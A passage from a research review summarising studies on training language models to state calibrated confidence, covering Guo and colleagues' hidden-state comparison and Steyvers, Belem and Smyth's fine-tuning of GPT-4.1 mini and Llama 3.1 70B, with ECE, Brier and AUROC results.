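Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, argue that confidence training only teaches a model to report a judgement it was already making, rather than teaching it to judge its answers. They trained a model on factual questions with a reward that is algebraically the same as RLCR's. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05, while accuracy hardly changed (0.345 to 0.358).

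A constant confidence of 0.358 would have had an ECE of zero, so the Brier score is more informative. It fell from 0.50 to 0.17. The constant would have scored 0.23, so the trained model's confidence must carry information about individual answers.

Guo and colleagues compared the model's hidden states before and after confidence training, at the point where it writes its confidence. The two sets of states had nearly the same overall structure in every layer, with similarity scores close to the maximum of 1. When they instead trained a model to insert a warning marker in the middle of its reasoning, the later layers changed much more. They conclude that confidence training sharpens a structure the original model already had.

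The result fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a small change in the hidden states could greatly change one number while barely affecting a measure of overall similarity. A stronger test would train a probe on the original model's hidden states and check whether it ranks answers as well as the trained model's stated confidence does. Ni and colleagues' earlier finding that models need few labelled answers to learn honest confidence also gives the conclusion some support.

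In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to teach GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers agreed, and trained the models to state the accuracy usually found at that level of agreement. For GPT-4.1 mini on new questions from the training domains, ECE fell by 0.57 and AUROC rose by 0.17 on average. Accuracy hardly changed, so a change in the number of errors can't explain the higher AUROC. The gains were smaller in domains absent from training, such as medicine and law.

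These models learned to express in a single answer the confidence that agreement among their repeated samples had already shown, which supports the idea that the signal was already there. Like sampling agreement, they can give high confidence to errors the model makes consistently, because those errors also get high confidence targets in training.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on this task didn't reliably improve stated confidence, or vice versa. Only training on both tasks together brought broader gains. The lack of reliable transfer between the tasks suggests that training doesn't simply give models access to one general sense of their own accuracy.
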